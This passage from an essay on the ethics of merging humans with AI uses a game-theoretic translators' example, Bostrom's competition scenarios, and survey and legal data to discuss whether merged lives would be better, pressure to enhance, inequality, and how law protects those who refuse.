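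If value depends on responses, we have to ask which responses count. If BW's present responses determine what is good for BW, then music isn't good for BW, whatever other people say about it. If what counts is how BW would respond after coming to know music fully, music may already be good for BW. The same applies to us and posthuman music. The drug raises the same problem for this view as the implant that made a listener love jingles raised for Lewis's theory. Unless defenders of the view can rule out such changes, they have to count a merger that made people love whatever they were given as a complete success.

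If value doesn't depend on anyone's responses, the drugged listener is mistaken about the noise, and posthumans may discover goods that have always been beyond us. But a merged person could be more intelligent than any human and still passionately love something worthless, so her gladness would be evidence only if her new faculties were good at detecting value. We could test whether those faculties detected pitch or found valid proofs, but we have no independent way to measure value.

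The independent view can remove the reason to merge. If magnificent music were valuable whether or not anybody could appreciate it, a separate AI could compose it and play it to an empty hall. Most people would think something was missing. They might prefer a mixed view, on which the good is someone appreciating music that deserves it. That would restore the cellist's reason to alter her own mind, but it would give her no reason to take the drug, which would delight her without helping her hear what makes the music good.

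Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, argues that Bostrom's case needs a universal basis for valuing things, that nobody can supply one, and that posthumanity is therefore an unintelligible idea with no moral force. This goes too far, because BW can understand the claim that music would be good for BW after treatment without believing that every possible mind values the same things. BW would keep other interests and could say how music fitted in with them. Vaccari's objection is stronger against a merger that left nothing of the person's present concerns. She would then have no basis of her own for calling the new life better, and a promise that she would love it would give her little reason to accept.

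## Whether people could refuse, and who would gain

Someone who can't tell whether a merged life would suit her could wait to see how other people's mergers turn out, but she may not be able to wait. Schneider told Horgan she worries that people will feel pressure to get implants to stay competitive at work or college, and said that enhancement should be "truly optional". If enough of her competitors merged, an unmerged person could lose her living even though no one had ordered her to merge.

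### Two translators

The pressure to enhance comes from the positional benefits of intelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, gives height as a clear example of a positional good. Taller men tend to earn more, so parents might sensibly pay for a taller child, but if everybody grew two inches, nobody would be better off. Intelligence also has intrinsic benefits, which don't depend on outdoing anyone.

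Suppose two translators, Ada and Ben, compete for the same clients. The table scores how well each one's life goes, with invented numbers:

| | Ben stays as he is | Ben merges |
|---|---|---|
| Ada stays as she is | Ada 3, Ben 3 | Ada 1, Ben 4 |
| Ada merges | Ada 4, Ben 1 | Ada 2, Ben 2 |

If Ben stays as he is, Ada gets 4 by merging and 3 by refusing. If Ben merges, she gets 2 by merging and 1 by refusing. She does better by merging in either case, and he can reason the same way about her. So both merge and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had merged.

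If people enhance themselves only to keep up with others, they are in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. *Enhancement and Equality* (Bognar, 2012) describes the same problem for parents who pay to make their children taller. Once every family has paid, a family that stops puts its own child at a disadvantage, so they all keep paying.

In the table, merging lowers a translator's score by 1 for the money, surgery and trouble involved. A translator who merges alone also takes clients worth 2 from the other. If both merge, neither gains clients, but each still loses the 1 point.

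Suppose merging brings Ada and Ben not just clients but also an intrinsic benefit *b*, such as the pleasure of understanding a difficult novel more deeply. If both merge, each now gets 2 + *b*. With a *b* of 0.5, they still merge and end up worse off, at 2.5 each. With a *b* of 2, they get 4 each and are glad they merged.

In general, let *k* be the cost of merging and *p* the value of the clients that a lone merged translator takes. Each translator will merge if *p* + *b* exceeds *k*, but when both merge, they are better off only if *b* alone exceeds *k*. People can therefore merge because of the positional benefit *p* without ending up any better off as a group, so a company's sales figures would be poor evidence that its customers had gained.

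People also differ in what they would enjoy. Suppose *b* is 2 for Ada and 0 for Ben, who has no wish to understand novels any better. Once Ada merges, Ben gets 2 if he merges too and 1 if he refuses, and he can't go back to the 3 he had before.

### If the competition never stops

Ada and Ben each make one choice, but in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers what might happen if such choices continued unrestrained for a very long time. He imagines uploaded minds that can copy and alter themselves. One of them might buy a module that does arithmetic better than she can, then others for language, planning and negotiation. Each module makes her more productive, and minds that refuse them earn less and make fewer copies of themselves. But the modules may work without any conscious experience. If minds kept handing over functions until the modules dealt directly with one another,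 the economy could be rich and highly sophisticated even though nobody in it felt anything.

In another of his scenarios, minds stay conscious but lose whatever doesn't help them compete. Humour, play and art may have spread among humans because they once helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. If constant work brings greater rewards in future, minds that take the evening off to hear music will gradually be outcompeted by those that keep working.

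Bostrom's argument doesn't need anyone's values to change, as Gandhi's did when he took the pills. A mind could love music for as long as it existed and still dwindle, because its rivals had gained an advantage by no longer listening to it.

Wiblin similarly argues that competition would squeeze the slower human part out of a merged mind, but slowness alone doesn't imply this. Computers that run AI still pair their fastest chips with slower general-purpose ones for jobs the fast chips do badly. Human tissue could last for the same reason, but only while it did something useful that no machine could do better.

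Bostrom doesn't think individual restraint would help, since the minds that hold back would dwindle. He argues that under such conditions the only remedy would be global coordination through what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. This could be a world government or a set of rules that everyone has to follow. A singleton could tax activities that crowd out what makes life worth living and subsidise those that preserve it. This remedy would worry Buterin, who fears a world government powerful enough to control AI.

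A calculation shows how much the argument depends on unchecked competition. Suppose minds that only work own 1% of the world's wealth, and their share grows in value by 3% a year. Minds that still make time for friends and music own the other 99%, which grows by 2% a year. The minds that only work would own half of all wealth after about 470 years. A tax that cut their wealth's growth to 2% would stop their share from rising.

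Even without the tax, the minds that kept their music would by then be more than 11,000 times as rich as when they started. They would have a smaller share of the wealth, but they would live no worse unless the workers could outbid them for something they needed, such as land or electricity. Bostrom's outcome therefore requires competition over scarce necessities as well as a lasting advantage for those who give things up.

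A large advantage would leave little time to agree on a tax. If the workers' wealth grew 50% a year relative to everyone else's, they would own half of everything in just over 11 years.

Competition between people has always had some limits. Many countries restrict working hours, and chess tournaments bar players from using engines. But a national limit on merging would be harder to maintain if Ada's clients could send their work to merged translators abroad. Bognar accepts that people would probably travel to get round a ban on enhancement, but points out that this wouldn't make the enhancement harmless.

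### The merged and the rest

Schneider also fears that if only an elite can afford enhancement, today's digital divide could become a "digital divide of the mind". Bostrom describes an extreme version in which rich children are so capable that poor children can't compete with them. He finds this disturbing even if nobody exploits the poor. Such a gap would also threaten the shared human nature that Fukuyama thinks equal rights depend on.

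Bognar models how such a divide might arise between people who start out equal. In the translators' case, suppose that when both merge, their clients realise that the AI does most of the translating and cut their fees so far that both score 0. Once Ada has merged, Ben does better to refuse and score 1. Only one of them can profit from merging, and Bognar expects it to be whoever was already better off and could more easily bear the risk.

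In his own model, *c* is the social cost when both people enhance themselves, on a scale where the advantage they compete for is worth 1. When *c* is greater than 1, he calculates that a fraction 1/*c* of the population will enhance themselves. That is half the population if *c* is 2 and a quarter if it is 4, so the enhanced elite gets smaller as the harm from widespread enhancement grows. The rest refuse, but only because the elite has left them no better option.

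In IEEE Spectrum's *The Ethics of Using Brain Implants to Upgrade Yourself*, the researcher Anders Sandberg says he isn't too worried about inequality, because devices and pills tend to get exponentially cheaper. He makes an exception for services whose price depends on people's salaries. An implant that needs a surgeon is partly such a service, and a company could also charge a monthly fee for the AI.

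Even when a device gets cheaper, people with less money may not catch up. Suppose the newest implant always costs $64,000, each model's price halves every year after its release, and each year's model doubles the output its owner would get from the previous one. Ada always buys the newest model. Ben can afford $8,000, so he always has the model from three years ago. His output doubles every year, but Ada always produces eight times as much. He would catch up within three years if the implants stopped improving.

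Bognar argues that new technology narrows inequality only if it spreads faster than inventors replace it. He compares enhancement with the medical discoveries of the eighteenth century, such as inoculation against smallpox, which only the rich could afford at first. By the early 1800s, members of the English royal family were living 12.5 years longer on average than the general population, after centuries of little difference. The treatments eventually reached everyone, and inoculating the rich first didn't make poorer people ill. Waiting to merge with AI would be more harmful in this respect, because a translator who hadn't merged would lose clients until she could.

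Early buyers might not stay ahead either. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) argues that if enhancements improved quickly, each group of enhanced people would soon have to compete with a better-equipped one. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and warns that people could be obsolete by their early twenties. Ada could avoid this only by upgrading repeatedly, perhaps with an operation each time.

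Another reply is that smarter people benefit everyone around them, including people who aren't enhanced. Sandberg says that people with high intelligence cooperate better, and that one extra IQ point might be worth about 1% of GDP. He suggests that everyone may have a reason to want other people enhanced but not themselves.

Suppose Ada's merger also gives Ben a benefit *s*. If he refuses to merge, he gets 1 + *s*, so he gains overall only if *s* is greater than the 2 he loses in clients. An overall gain is unlikely if Ada is a rival translator, but much more likely if she is a medical researcher who finds a treatment he needs, because he never competed with her. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the kind of work, and it is weaker wherever a separate AI could supply the same benefit.

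Sandberg also thinks enhancement would most help people whose lives suffer from low intelligence, and Bostrom points out that correcting serious genetic defects may prove easier than improving healthy people. Today's implants likewise go to people with paralysis or illness. Enhancement could therefore begin by narrowing some inequalities, though it is unclear what would happen once healthy people could buy implants.

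Bostrom considers subsidizing enhancement, or providing it free to children of poor parents, to reduce the gap. He adds that anyone willing to restrict parents' freedom for the sake of equality could require some enhancements for every child instead of banning them. In most cases, he doesn't think the law should require them for the foreseeable future. If everyone merged with AI, the divide Schneider fears would disappear, but making merger compulsory would take away the choice she wants to protect.

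### What people say they want

The most detailed survey on brain chips is now several years old. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports what Americans thought in autumn 2021, before ChatGPT and before Neuralink had put an implant in anyone. Later surveys are less detailed, and the wording varies:

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States, 2016 | A surgically implanted chip for a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information" | About two-thirds would not want one |
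| Pew, United States, 2021 | A chip to process information "far more quickly and accurately" | 78% would not want one, 20% would |
| YouGov, 17 markets, 2024 | Getting a chip implanted in the brain if the technology became commercially available | 20% would consider it |

The wording in the second row comes from Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains*, a later summary of the same survey. Pew's 20% and YouGov's figure aren't directly comparable, because considering an implant is a weaker commitment than wanting one.

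None of these questions covers what people would do if their colleagues already had the chip. In the translators' case, that would be like asking Ada whether she wants to merge without telling her that Ben has. The 78% who don't want a chip might still get one to keep their jobs. In Pew's survey, 60% of Americans thought that if brain chips became widespread, most people would feel pressure to have one. The survey also found that 57% expected the chips to widen the gap between higher and lower earners, while only 10% expected them to narrow it.

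Opinions also depended on what the chip was for and whether people could control it. Some 77% favoured implants to help paralysed people move. Only 25% favoured chips that would let people search the internet by thought, the question closest to merging with AI, and 42% opposed them. If people could switch the effects on and off, 59% would find widespread use more acceptable.

More recent evidence suggests that opinion is dividing. *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies* (Frascaria, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports surveys of 1,000 people in Switzerland in 2023 and another 1,078 in 2025. Respondents were sorted into convinced, considering and sceptical groups, and the convinced and sceptical groups both grew. The convinced became less attached to transhumanist beliefs and more moderate about risks and benefits, which suggests that interest is spreading beyond committed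 enthusiasts. But the surveys covered devices worn outside the body as well as implants, so they don't show that more people want brain surgery.

In March 2026, 20 members of the British public met online three times to discuss devices that read brain signals or send signals to the brain. According to Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata*, many accepted devices that warn drivers of tiredness but opposed using brain data to track employees' focus or students' productivity. They worried that people would find it hard to withdraw consent from an employer or a teacher. Most also opposed a blanket ban, partly because they thought it would put the UK at an economic disadvantage. Countries may face the same pressure as Ada and Ben, with each allowing uses that it might prefer no country allowed.

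### What the law protects

Most laws on neurotechnology protect brain data. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that makes brain-reading headsets, to delete data it had collected from a former senator. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed protections in 2025.

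These laws could help Ada if the supplier of her implant tried to sell recordings of her brain. They do little for Ben, because someone who refuses an implant has no implant data to protect. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator that commissioned the citizens' jury, is preparing guidance, but it also concerns data.

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity, and advises against non-medical use by children. But it isn't legally binding, so an employee fired for refusing an implant couldn't rely on it in court unless her country had made its principles law.

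Some American states come closer to protecting refusal. Pew notes that they have banned employers from requiring staff to have microchips or other implants. Such a ban would stop a translation agency from ordering Ben to get an implant, but it wouldn't by itself stop the agency from setting a daily target that only merged translators could meet. It also wouldn't help him if he worked for himself, because clients who choose a faster translator aren't requiring him to do anything.

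Protecting Ben fully would mean compensating him for what he loses when others merge. Bostrom suggests a principle for this when he says that, in a simple world, governments should tax enhancements that harm other people and subsidise those that help them. Suppose a translator who merges alone must pay the one who refuses 2, the value of the clients she takes. She then gets 2 + *b*, compared with 3 if neither merges, and the one who refuses keeps his 3. Each translator now has a reason to merge only if *b* is greater than 1, which is also when both would gain from merging.

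No country has such a tax, and it would be difficult to design. Bostrom warns that even the net size of an enhancement's effects on other people can be hard to determine. A tax office would have to work out how much of Ada's income came from outdoing Ben and how much from work nobody could have done before. It also couldn't collect from a merged translator in another country.
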